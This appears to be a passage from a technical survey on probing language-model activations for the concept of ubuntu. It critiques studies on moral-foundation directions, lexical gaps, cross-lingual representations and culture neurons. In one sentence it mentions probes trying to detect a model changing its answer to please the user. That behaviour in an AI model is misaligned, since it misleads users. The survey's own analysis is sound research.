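If ubuntu and care usually occur together in the texts, their probe scores will be correlated even when the model encodes the concepts separately. The comparison therefore needs scenarios in which the two occur independently.

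### Sampling noise

In the invented example, 66% of the ubuntu direction lies outside the plane of care and loyalty. That part might contain whatever makes ubuntu distinctive, or it might be mostly error. A direction estimated from 20 stories partly reflects incidental details of those stories. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this error is nearly perpendicular to the plane, so almost all of it falls outside.

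Estimating the ubuntu direction again from a separate set of stories of the same size would check this. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the cosine between them is roughly the share of each estimate that is reproducible. A cosine of 0.4 would mean that about 60% of the direction is noise, leaving only 6% for anything distinctive, while a cosine of 0.93 would leave 59%.

Noise also makes concepts look more different from each other than they are. If the estimated directions for ubuntu and care each have a cosine of only 0.5 with a new estimate of the same direction, then a single shared direction would produce a cosine of 0.5 between ubuntu and care.

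*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) measured how many stories it takes to get a stable direction. Language models wrote stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as care and harm, and each pair's direction was the average activation for one side minus that for the other. With 8 stories per side, the typical direction separated new stories with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but two directions for the same pair built from different sets of 8 had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. The cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93 with 128 stories per side, and to above 0.99 with 500. A probe can therefore classify stories well even when it is built from too few stories to compare its direction reliably with others.

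Some concepts need more stories than others before their directions settle. In all three models that Scherbakov and colleagues compared, loyalty versus betrayal was among the slowest 5% of pairs to settle, and the pairs concerning honour and shame were in the slowest third. Directions settled more slowly when the stories for the two sides used similar words, as careful ubuntu scenarios would by design.

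Neutral passages are easier to add than ubuntu stories, but adding them reduces only part of the error in the estimated direction. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of these vectors falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random reference examples. They held the concept's examples fixed, so the error from having only a few ubuntu stories would remain.

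Many studies resample their existing examples with replacement. This is convenient, but it makes the results look better than they are because each resample reuses many of the same examples. Even if 32 sentence pairs had nothing in common, their average difference would have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the average difference computed from a resample of those pairs.

The two sets of stories should also come from different writers. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built emotion directions in a speech model from one half of the ten speakers and compared them with directions built from the other half. The anger direction from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other half and 0.60 with the surprise direction. When all the directions came from the same speakers, the shared voices accounted for roughly a third of the apparent similarity between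 emotions.

### Directions for the moral foundations

Reblitz-Richardson's study of moral foundations is the most detailed comparison of this kind for moral concepts. It used the five foundations described earlier plus a sixth, liberty, with 32 sentence pairs for training and 8 for testing per foundation. Each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The models were OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B, and OLMoE-1B-7B, which passes each token through 8 of 64 small "expert" networks in every layer. Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe per foundation at every layer and compared the directions of the six probes at each layer.

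The study distinguishes three patterns:

| Pattern | Cosines between foundations | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Near 1 | The model registers moral content but not its kind |
| Isolation | Near 0 | The model separates the kinds but does not relate them |
| Integration | In between, with some pairs closer than others | The kinds are distinct but share a component |

In the later layers of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between pairs of moral foundations ranged from 0.23 to 0.27. At layer 7, where it was 0.26, loyalty and authority were the closest pair (0.33) and care and authority the furthest apart (0.19). The other two models had similar averages. Pairs of the six matched non-moral properties described earlier averaged only 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the foundations are integrated, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also reports distinct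 linear directions for them.

The shared component may not be specifically moral, since sentences about betrayal or cruelty are also emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this but did not test emotional, non-moral concepts, the control that would settle the question. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the largest component common to their 1,036 directions separated good from bad in a very general sense. The average of their directions also overlapped with a direction that separated five-star from one-star product reviews.

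Noise affects these figures too. In the later layers, resampling gave cosines of just over 0.8, not far above the 0.71 that unrelated pairs would give. By a rough calculation, directions built from entirely new pairs would have a cosine of about 0.5 with the originals. Without noise, the cosine between foundations would also be about 0.5 instead of 0.26, still well below the 1 that would mean they share a single direction. The calculation assumes a difference of means, so it is only a guide for trained probes.

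The effective dimension is less informative. It was five at every layer of every model, but Reblitz-Richardson first subtracted the average of the six directions, and six directions can span at most five dimensions after that subtraction. Six random directions would also give five, as did OLMo-2 1B before any training. Reblitz-Richardson claims only that the result rules out collapse, but it may not do even that, because subtracting the average removes what the directions share. Six copies of one direction, each with a little random error, would also give five. The low cosines are better evidence against collapse.

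Reblitz-Richardson also tested a prediction from psychology. Moral Foundations Theory groups care, fairness and liberty as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" ones, which hold groups together. If the model's representations matched this grouping, cosines within each group should be higher than cosines between the groups. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the lowest *p*-value the test could produce was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The *p*-values in OLMo-2 1B ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, which do not support the grouping but cannot exclude a small effect.

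In the cluster analysis, care and sanctity were grouped together most often, sharing a cluster at 10 of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protection. However, at two of the three layers for which the study reports every cosine, care was closer to fairness than to sanctity. When Reblitz-Richardson sorted the moral sentences by their activations alone, the clusters hardly matched the foundations, scoring 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A trained probe can distinguish the foundations, but the differences between them account for little of the variation in the activations.

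### Directions for moral dilemmas

The same study tests whether a complex moral concept is a combination of simpler ones. Reblitz-Richardson had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more pain. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each pair to separate its dilemmas from matched neutral sentences, then used the formula for *S* to calculate how much of each dilemma direction lay in the plane of its two foundations.

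At each dilemma type's best layer, the average share was 11.8%, compared with 4.4% for the planes of foundations that the dilemma did not involve. Picking the best layer inflates the first figure, but the difference remains when averaging over all layers (9.1% versus 3.9%). The two foundations usually contributed about equally. The results suggest that the model represents a care–authority dilemma partly in terms of care and authority.

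All six foundations together accounted for only 10.9% of the direction, averaged over layers. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the rest as a representation of moral conflict itself, but noise and writing style are at least as plausible. Each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs, and the study counted its direction as stable if resamples had an average cosine above 0.7, a threshold that unrelated pairs could also meet. The dilemmas were also short narratives, while the foundation sentences were plain statements. The dilemma and foundation directions formed separate clusters until Reblitz-Richardson removed everything outside the space of the six foundations, which suggests that writing style had caused much of the separation.

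An ubuntu direction that lay 88% outside the plane of care and loyalty would be open to the same explanations.

### Ubuntu as a kind of care

A model might also encode ubuntu as a sub-kind of a broader concept, as a dolphin is a kind of mammal. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four open models. They fitted a linear map from a model's activation for an item, such as "Tokyo", to its later activation for the parent, "Japan". They then reversed the map to get a direction for each parent, and tested these directions on branches of the hierarchy left out of training.

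The directions identified the right parent in 74–84% of cases, depending on the model, and in less than 2% when the researchers shuffled the parents' labels. Editing activations with these directions could also change the model's answers. For example, subtracting the direction for France from the activation for "Paris" and adding the one for Germany should make the model favour Germany as the place that Paris is part of. In Llama 3.1 8B, such edits worked 56% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random directions of the same size. Some edits also changed answers at higher levels. After an edit that moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia, and Africa to Asia.

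The results varied by model and subject. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the parents of organisms with 80% accuracy, but edits using them succeeded only 12% of the time. The directions that changed answers worked much less well outside the domain used to fit them, so maps fitted to places or animals may not work for moral concepts.

Every item in these hierarchies also had exactly one parent. On Metz's account, ubuntu requires both good-will and shared identity, so it would need at least two parents. Sakata and colleagues leave such concepts to future work.

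A sub-kind may also have a recognisable geometric relation to its parent concept. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) found an average cosine of about 0.72 between the vectors for concepts such as "dog" and those for their parents, such as "mammal". The difference between the two vectors was nearly perpendicular to the parent vector. If ubuntu were a kind of care in this sense, its vector would be the care vector plus a vector nearly perpendicular to it. This pattern is weak evidence by itself, since *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reproduced it in a model built only from how often words occur together.

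Cosine similarity cannot show which of two concepts includes the other, because it is the same in both directions. Scores on individual texts might show this. If ubuntu is a kind of care, then ubuntu stories should score high on care, while care stories should score lower on ubuntu. Gangloff tried this with 520 pairs of mathematical concepts in which one includes the other, as "group" includes "abelian group". The scores differed in the predicted direction in 54–59% of pairs, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

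Gangloff trained another probe on statements that an object belongs to a category. The probe separated true statements from near misses, such as calling a non-abelian group abelian, with an AUROC of about 0.85 in one model and 0.98 in a larger one. The models therefore represented this relation, but the usual method of averaging texts about a concept did not detect it.

Near misses would also be useful for ubuntu. In the design with four equal cells, the man who pays but will not visit shows care without ubuntu, while preparing a festival with neighbours is a case of ubuntu without care. A model that treated ubuntu as a kind of care should not classify the festival as ubuntu. An ubuntu probe that consistently scored cases like the festival above equally moral cases with neither concept would be evidence against the sub-kind hypothesis, at least for someone who accepts Metz's labels.

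### One concept with several directions

Research on answer correctness suggests that a model can encode one concept in different directions for different tasks, so finding separate directions may not support the claim that ubuntu is a separate concept. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to recognise correct answers in seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The activations clustered mainly by task and only secondarily by whether the answer was correct.

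Other studies found even lower values. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) tested five models and found that most cosines between correctness directions for three tasks were below 0.17. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a cosine of 0.08 between the directions for two datasets, although a probe trained on the second dataset had an AUROC of 0.99 on that dataset.

Researchers disagree about whether such results mean that models have several notions of correctness. Azizian and colleagues argue that the signal is specific to each task. A probe trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself. Ying and colleagues argue that models have both general and specific directions, and that a probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of them. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on factual, logical, fictional or ethical truth failed to detect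 when the model had changed its answer to please the user, but a single probe trained on all the domains worked well on each.

That success does not settle the dispute. Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on every task did nearly as well as separate probes for each task, but adding up the separate probes' weights worked about equally well. A joint probe may therefore find something general or just combine several specific signals.

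Directions for moral foundations also depend on the sentences used to estimate them. Reblitz-Richardson estimated directions for OLMo-2 7B a second time from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenarios written and validated by psychologists. Directions for the same foundation from the two sources had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. When the same method was applied only to Reblitz-Richardson's own sentences, directions for different foundations had an average cosine of 0.41 at a nearby layer. Much of the gap may be noise, since there were only five vignettes per foundation, but the source of the sentences appears to matter at least as much as the foundation. An ubuntu direction built from village stories and a care direction built from hospital stories would therefore differ even if the model did not encode the two concepts separately.

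A high cosine does not prove that two concepts are the same. Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine of 0.85 between the directions for warmth versus coldness and care versus harm, but with 1,000 stories per side, the directions differed by far more than noise could explain. The difference might still come from vocabulary.

The choice of contrast can also raise the cosine similarity between two concept directions. A direction for ubuntu versus selfishness will probably lie close to one for care versus selfishness, since both separate kind people from unkind ones.

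### What matched scenarios would have to show

The ubuntu, care, loyalty and solidarity stories should therefore share settings, characters, writers and styles. Scherbakov and colleagues had a language model invent one situation and then write both stories of a pair from it. Word counts alone still separated the two sides with a median AUROC of 0.986, so stories about the same situation can differ in vocabulary. In a check on ten pairs, replacing the 60 most distinctive words changed most of the directions only slightly.

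With matched stories, a researcher can estimate each direction separately in each setting. If the model has a concept of ubuntu, its direction in stories about illness should resemble its direction in stories about harvests more than it resembles the care direction in stories about illness. The cosines in this table are invented:

| Comparison | Concept matters more | Setting matters more |
|---|---|---|
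| Ubuntu in illness stories and ubuntu in harvest stories | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Ubuntu in illness stories and care in illness stories | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The right-hand column would show that the low cosine of 0.2 came from the setting. The model could still have the concept, since general and setting-specific directions may coexist. But an equally low cosine between ubuntu and care could not count as evidence that they are separate concepts.

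The researcher should also test whether the part of the ubuntu direction outside the related concepts carries any information. To do this, they would remove the care, loyalty and solidarity directions from the activations, train a new ubuntu probe on what remains, and test it on unfamiliar settings and writers, because a probe that had only learned noise would not work on new stories. Ying and colleagues used a similar procedure for truth. After they removed four general directions, new probes still worked in the domain on which they were trained, but their accuracy fell towards chance in others, which showed that the remaining signal was specific to each domain.

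Removing a poorly estimated care direction leaves some information about care behind, so the procedure needs a control. The researcher could label a second set of care stories as if they illustrated a new concept and run the same steps. If a new probe could still detect these stories after the removal, the ubuntu probe's success would not be evidence of anything beyond care.

Even if the ubuntu probe passed and the control failed, as it should, the probe might still be detecting a simpler property, such as spending time together. Another scenario can test for this. Suppose a local politician eats with a sick neighbour's family every evening, but only to win their votes. He shares their company without goodwill, so if the probe scored him as high as a sincere neighbour, it would be detecting company instead of ubuntu.

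## Comparing words and their uses across languages

The tests so far depend on stories that a researcher has written and labelled. A researcher can also check whether a model encodes ubuntu separately by recording the model's activation at the word *ubuntu* in ordinary Zulu sentences and measuring how close it lies to the activations for English words such as "kindness", "loyalty" or "humanity". A very close match would suggest that the model has merged two concepts. The researcher doesn't have to choose between Metz's account and the welfare reading, because the people who wrote the sentences have already decided how to use the word.

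### Words without a translation

A lexical gap is a concept that has a single word in one language but not in another. German *Schadenfreude*, pleasure at someone else's misfortune, is a gap in English. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) tests whether activations reveal such gaps, using Korean and English adjectives for emotions.

The words came from a dataset that marks words with no translation. It supplied 209 Korean adjectives with an English translation and 19 without, and 235 English adjectives with a Korean translation and 27 without, including "lovesick". Jung and colleagues put every word into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean equivalent, and ran the sentences through small models trained only on Korean and English. They kept the ten combinations of model and layer that best distinguished true translations from mismatched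 pairs.

For each word they then found the closest word in the other language. Plain cosine similarity is a poor guide here, because some words lie close to nearly everything, so they used a corrected score:

score(*x*, *y*) = 2 cos(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)

Here *r*(*x*) is the average cosine between *x* and its ten nearest words in the other language, and *r*(*y*) is the same for *y*. A match scores high only if its cosine is well above these averages. For example, if both averages were 0.5, a best match with a cosine of 0.8 would score 0.6, and one with a cosine of 0.6 would score 0.2.

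Jung and colleagues repeated this in 4,000 versions of the activation space for each language, combining the ten choices of model and layer with four ways of transforming the activations and 100 random selections of test words. Gap words had weaker best matches than words with translations in 94% of the spaces for Korean and 97% for English. A classifier that combined scores from several spaces reached an AUROC of 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English. It flagged 18 of the 19 Korean gaps and 26 of the 27 English ones, but it also flagged some words that have translations.

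The 94% and 97% are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same few gap words appear in every space, so the spaces are not independent tests, and any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success. The number of gaps flagged also depended on the classifier's settings. With a much weaker penalty on large weights, it flagged only 11 Korean and 19 English gaps, although the AUROCs hardly changed. The AUROCs are the better summary, and they indicate a moderate difference between the two groups of words.

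The measure is also too noisy to support conclusions about a single word. Even for test adjectives that had a translation, the closest word in the other language was the correct one at most about 42% of the time.

### Rare words and moral words

Jung and colleagues did not control for how common the words were, which could explain part of their result. In *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, Peng and Søgaard (2024) compared nouns in English and six other languages and found that words for abstract concepts matched their translations better than words for physical things did. After they fitted a map between French and English in Llama 2 13B, the English word closest to a French one was the correct translation for 63% of abstract concepts and 50% of physical ones. They attributed this difference to word frequency. The abstract words occurred a median of 12,787 times in English Wikipedia,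 compared with 5,122 for the physical ones.

Words with no equivalent in the other language may well be rarer than words with one. If so, some of the weak matches would occur because the models had learned little about those words. Comparing each gap word with a translatable word of similar frequency would show how much of the effect was not due to rarity.

The problem is more serious for ubuntu, because a model that had learned almost nothing about the Zulu word could also place it far from every English word. A weak match could therefore mean either that the model lacks the concept or that it represents the concept as distinct from any English one. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) deals with a similar problem in question answering. It tested about 80 models in English and in the local languages of 13 places, on questions about the local culture and on questions unrelated to it. The unrelated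 questions measured how much worse a model was in the local language overall, and subtracting this left the effect of language on access to cultural knowledge. Models were consistently better in English on the unrelated questions, but the results on the cultural ones were mixed.

A researcher could make the same kind of comparison for *ubuntu* by measuring how closely the model matches ordinary Zulu words of similar frequency to their English translations. The results would suggest something special about *ubuntu* only if its match were clearly weaker than theirs.

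Jung and colleagues did not test moral vocabulary, so their Korean–English figures do not carry over to it. When they added non-emotion adjectives to the words used to fit the transformations, gaps became substantially harder to detect in English. They also left out words with more than one translation, which could exclude many moral terms. *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages* (2023), which studied 83 concepts, found that abstract concepts were less stable across languages than concrete ones. Moral words that do have translations may therefore match them only loosely, which would make a gap such as *ubuntu* stand out less. English has also borrowed "ubuntu", so the researcher would have to exclude it from the English candidates.

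### Concepts as clouds of uses

The one Korean gap that the classifier missed has two meanings, "enraged" and "in one's glory", and only one of them lacks an English equivalent. A single sentence such as "I am X" can't separate the two. *Language Unalignability* (Hsieh and Lian, 2026) proposes representing a concept by all its uses instead. Its example is the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, which acknowledges someone's hard work. People say it to subordinates, to colleagues and in service encounters, and they can also mean it ironically. Translating it as "good job" every time loses these differences.

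To build what Hsieh and Lian call a usage cloud, a researcher collects many sentences that contain a phrase and records the activation at the phrase in each one. Each activation is a point in the cloud. The sentences should all come from one period because meanings change. Mandarin *qíng* now means feeling or affection, but in classical texts it centred on the facts of a situation.

Let A be the cloud for *xīnkǔ le*, B the cloud for "good job", and τ a map that assigns a new position to each point in A. Hsieh and Lian require a faithful map to carry the centre of A, which is the average of its points, to within a small distance ε of the centre of B:

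‖τ(μ_A) − μ_B‖ < ε

They also require the mapping to preserve the cloud's internal arrangement. For each use, the researcher ranks the others from nearest to farthest, and the average change in these ranks after the mapping must stay below a limit δ. For instance, ironic uses that were close together should stay close. If no mapping meets both conditions, the two concepts are unalignable at those tolerances. Hsieh and Lian argue that standard translation benchmarks test only the condition on the centre.

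### Where the map may land

Whether any pair of concepts is unalignable depends on where the map may send the points. If it may send them anywhere in the activation space, a researcher can simply shift the whole Mandarin cloud until the two centres coincide:

τ(*v*) = *v* + (μ_B − μ_A)

The map keeps the distances within the cloud, and therefore their rankings, the same, so it meets both conditions perfectly. This works for any two clouds, even those for *xīnkǔ le* and "umbrella", so any two concepts would count as alignable.

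Hsieh and Lian's definition avoids this result because it specifies a map from A into B, so every Mandarin use must correspond to an observed English use. Suppose, for example, that four Mandarin uses lie on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, and four English uses at 20, 21, 23 and 28. Adding 17.5 to the Mandarin positions gives 17.5, 18.5, 27.5 and 28.5. This matches the English average of 23 and keeps each Mandarin use's nearest neighbour the same, but none of the new positions is an observed English use. The Mandarin uses form two pairs whose members are each other's nearest neighbours, while the English uses contain only one such pair, 20 and 21, so no one-to-one map onto the English uses can preserve the nearest neighbours.

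The restriction makes the definition meaningful, but it also makes the answer depend on how many sentences the researcher collected. If the researcher found a fifth English use at 28.5, the Mandarin uses could map to 20, 21, 28 and 28.5. They would keep all their rankings, and their average would be less than 0.3 from the new English centre. So too small a sample can make concepts look unalignable. A map from a large English cloud into a small Zulu one would tend to fail more easily than a map in the other direction.

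Another problem is that the definition applies the map to the centre of the Mandarin cloud. The map is defined only on the observed uses, and the centre is usually not one of them. The example above uses the average of the mapped points instead. Hsieh and Lian also don't say whether several Mandarin uses may map to the same English use, or how to rank any resulting ties.

Hsieh and Lian do not compute unalignability for *xīnkǔ le* or any other concept. Their illustration uses synthetic clouds of points and measures how far apart paired points remain after the best shift, rotation and rescaling. Those operations do not change the neighbour rankings, so a large remaining distance does not violate the condition on rankings, contrary to Hsieh and Lian's claim. The illustration also shows "good job" as a cloud with no distinct groups of uses, although English speakers can also say it ironically.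 The paper's one experiment on models tests translation to and from Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan, not the alignment of individual concepts.

Another measure that Hsieh and Lian propose would be easier to apply to *ubuntu*. A researcher would translate a set of Zulu sentences containing the word into English and back, then check whether the distances between the sentences' activations kept the same order. If uses at funerals and uses in political speeches were far apart before the round trip and close together after it, the translation would have removed a distinction. However, a translator that left *ubuntu* untranslated in the English text might score well without conveying what it means.

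### English-like representations in the middle layers

A model may pass other languages through something like an English stage even when it isn't asked to translate. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) examined this in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* with the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activations into words using the model's own final step. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote French sentences about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in earlier layers before the model produced *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. Nouns and verbs showed this pattern more often than grammatical words did.

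How often the English equivalent appeared varied by model. When the output was Mandarin, it appeared for 41% of words in Aya-23, which covers 23 languages, and for 71% in Gemma 2, which was trained mainly on English. Schut and colleagues could also steer the models towards a topic by adding a direction to the activations, and this worked better when the direction was computed from English sentences than from sentences in the output language. They conclude that the models make key decisions in a space closest to English.

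Other ways of measuring this give different answers. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same activations. The logit lens gave much more weight to English than did a method that matches each activation to the language whose typical activations it most resembles. A version of the lens that corrects for differences between layers also favoured the language of the task. English was more prominent in Llama 2 than in more multilingual models such as Apertus. The study left out languages with very little text available for training, so its results may not hold for them.

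Some of the English in the middle layers may also be a default choice of output language, which would not show that the model has replaced a foreign concept with an English one. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took activations from prompts that a model translated well and copied them, one layer at a time, into prompts that it translated badly. In a small Gemma 3 model with 34 layers, activations copied at layer 16 from prompts with English output usually switched the output to English, and activations from unrelated sentences did so equally well. The sentence's content began to transfer only at layer 17. In a reading test, copying the activation for the same question in another language gave an accuracy of 22% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while activations from other questions never gave more than about 26%. The English default also came before the content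 in two other models.

A model's activations are also closer to those for English in some languages than in others. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found that activations for several languages converged near those for English in the middle layers, but those for Japanese and Korean did not fully converge. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that activations during reasoning were closer to those for English in languages with more training text. For Thai, which has a moderate amount, they were closer when the model got the answer right. Activations for Zulu might therefore be further from those for English than activations for French are, but this could be because the model processes Zulu less well.

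*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to moral vocabulary because it compared directions for value concepts across languages. Inconsistencies were more likely between high-resource and low-resource languages, which could reflect different values or just a shortage of training text.

### What could happen to a minority concept

The most direct evidence on how well a shared representation captures rare or language-specific meanings comes from an experiment with ordinary nouns. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, recorded activations while EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages, translated a word such as "mill" between several pairs of languages. They averaged these activations and inserted the average while the model was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French.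 If the model then wrote *moulin*, French for "mill", the inserted activation must have carried the concept in a form that French shares with the other languages.

Such replacements worked about as well as ordinary translation for most language pairs. For output in Chinese or Russian, averaged activations from languages other than English worked at least as well as activations from English alone, so the shared form in this model is not simply English.

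The model got rare words wrong more often than common ones. It also produced terms that were broader than expected, such as "drink" for "liquor", more often than narrower ones. Averaging over languages favoured the meaning that most of them shared. For example, the result for the French word *avocat* changed from "avocado" to "attorney".

By analogy, a model might represent *ubuntu* as "humanity" or "kindness", which are broader and have equivalents in many more languages. Having merged ubuntu with a related concept, it might rate the man who pays but will not visit as highly as a neighbour who does both. But Körner and colleagues did the averaging themselves, so an activation from one language could still carry a meaning that the average loses. All their nouns also had translations in every language they used. EuroLLM had no Swahili in its training data and largely failed to translate it,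 so it would be a poor model for studying *utu*, the Swahili cognate of *ubuntu*.

An English-like representation could also preserve the concept. English speakers can explain ubuntu in several words, and philosophers such as Metz have written at length about it in English. A model could therefore learn a separate direction for it from English text alone.

A researcher could look for a loss directly by training an ubuntu probe at each layer on matched stories in Zulu. If the probes worked at one layer but failed at later ones, the model would have stopped encoding the difference between the stories in a linear form, at least at that position in the text. If a probe trained on the Zulu stories also worked on English translations of new stories, the model would have kept the difference in a form that the two languages share.

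## Neurons and sparse features linked to particular cultures

Probing starts with a concept and searches the model's activations for it. Researchers can also start with the model's own units, record which texts activate each one, and look for what those texts have in common. If some units responded only to one culture, they would be natural places to look for that culture's moral concepts.

The smallest such unit is a neuron. An MLP turns the incoming activation into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to each, and combines the results into its output. Each number in the list is a neuron's value, and the neuron "fires" when that value is above zero. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers.

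### Scoring neurons by entropy

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, adapted a score that other researchers had designed to find neurons for particular languages. For each neuron, they measured *q*ₘ, the share of tokens on which it fires in texts from culture *m*. Dividing each share by the total over all cultures gives proportions *p*ₘ that add up to 1. The score is the entropy of these proportions:

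*H* = −Σ *p*ₘ ln *p*ₘ

Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of tokens for one culture and 5% for each of five others. Dividing each rate by their total, 85%, gives proportions of 0.706 for the first culture and 0.059 for each of the rest. The entropy *H* of these proportions, using natural logarithms, is about 1.08. A neuron that fired equally often for all six cultures would score ln 6, or 1.79, and one that fired for a single culture would score 0. Namazifard and Galke selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores.

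The score doesn't depend on how often a neuron fires overall. Rates of 0.6% and 0.05% would also give 1.08, so the original method for languages adds a minimum firing rate. A neuron for a rare concept could fall below that minimum even if it were highly selective. A neuron can also have a low score while favouring several cultures. If it fired on 30% of tokens in each of three cultures and never in the other three, it would score ln 3, or 1.10, almost the same as the first example.

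The texts came from 69 existing datasets covering English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian culture, and totaled 85.2 million tokens. They included proverbs, poems, slang, descriptions of norms, and survey answers rewritten as statements, such as the German for "Family is important in my life". Namazifard and Galke used 10 million tokens per culture to score the neurons of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B.

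Since each culture in the dataset has its own language, a neuron that fires on Persian texts may respond only to the Persian language. Namazifard and Galke therefore also scored the neurons on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. They then removed the neurons specific to Persian from the set for Persian culture, and did the same for the other five cultures. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, and they call these "pure" culture neurons.

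They then set groups of neurons to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Zeroing all of a culture's neurons increased perplexity the most on that culture's texts. The pure neurons alone accounted for about 76.3% of that effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity on other cultures' texts changed little, and zeroing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. The pattern was similar in all four models.

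The random control shows that removing just any neurons does not cause the same damage, but the pure neurons may respond to style rather than culture. Wikipedia is written in an encyclopaedic style, while the cultural texts include slang and poetry. A neuron that fires on informal Persian but rarely on Wikipedia articles would remain after the subtraction, and ablating it would make Persian slang harder to predict. Persian slang and poetry about subjects unrelated to Iran would be a better control.

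Namazifard and Galke also found no pure neurons common to all six cultures, and concluded that cultural representations are highly specific. But a neuron that fires equally often for every culture has the highest possible entropy, so their score could hardly have selected one. In the original abstract, they wrote that culture neurons can be adjusted independently of language neurons and of other cultures' neurons. Namazifard and Galke Poech (2025) changed this to "largely independently" in the published version.

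Researchers who study language neurons have raised other problems with counting how often a neuron fires. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the count ignores differences among negative activation values. Using the full range of values, the study found neurons whose removal did up to 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to performance in the target language. *CRANE* (2026) instead defines a neuron as specific to a language only if intervening on it harms performance in that language more than in others.

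### Scoring neurons by their effect on answers

In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) object that culture, unlike language, does not appear in every token. Every word of a Persian sentence is Persian, but perhaps only one refers to an Iranian custom, so a neuron that responded to that word would fire on very few tokens.

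Yamamoto and colleagues therefore scored neurons by how much they contribute to correct answers about everyday life in different countries. If *n* is a neuron's value and *P* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, the score is

*s* = *n* × ∂*P*/∂*n*

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which *P* changes as *n* changes. The product estimates how far *P* would fall if the neuron were set to zero. For example, a neuron with a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.03 scores 0.06, so setting it to zero should lower *P* by about six percentage points. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the neuron's value falls to zero, but a single run produces estimates for every neuron. Yamamoto and colleagues took each neuron's highest score over all tokens, so a single word could give a neuron a high score.

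The multiple-choice questions came from BLEnD, which covers 16 countries and regions. One is about a common snack among preschool children in the UK. The researchers subtracted each neuron's score on the answer options alone from its score with the question included, because some neurons only help with the multiple-choice format. They also discarded the neurons that mattered most in a reading exercise whose answer was always a country named in the passage, since these might respond only to the country's name.

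The remaining neurons, called "culture-general", made up less than 1% of the neurons in each of six models. The table shows the effect of ablating 8,087 of them in the chat version of Gemma 3 12B.

| Test | Guessing | Intact model | Random neurons ablated | Culture-general neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life by country (BLEnD) | 25.0 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 37.9 |
| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 25.0 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 62.0 |
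| Etiquette (NormAd) | 33.3 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 52.0 |
| Answers to values surveys (WorldValuesBench) | 49.9 | 64.1 | 64.0 | 58.5 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 20.0 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 75.1 |
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 50.0 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 78.7 |

Yamamoto and colleagues selected the neurons using questions about food, work and sport, but ablating them also lowered the BLEnD scores in the table, which cover education, family and holidays. The evidence was weaker for norms and values. The drop was statistically significant in all six models for BLEnD, in five for etiquette, and in only three for values surveys. In Llama 3.1 8B, common-sense accuracy also fell, from 76.7% to 52.0%, which means that many of the neurons ablated in that model were not specifically cultural.

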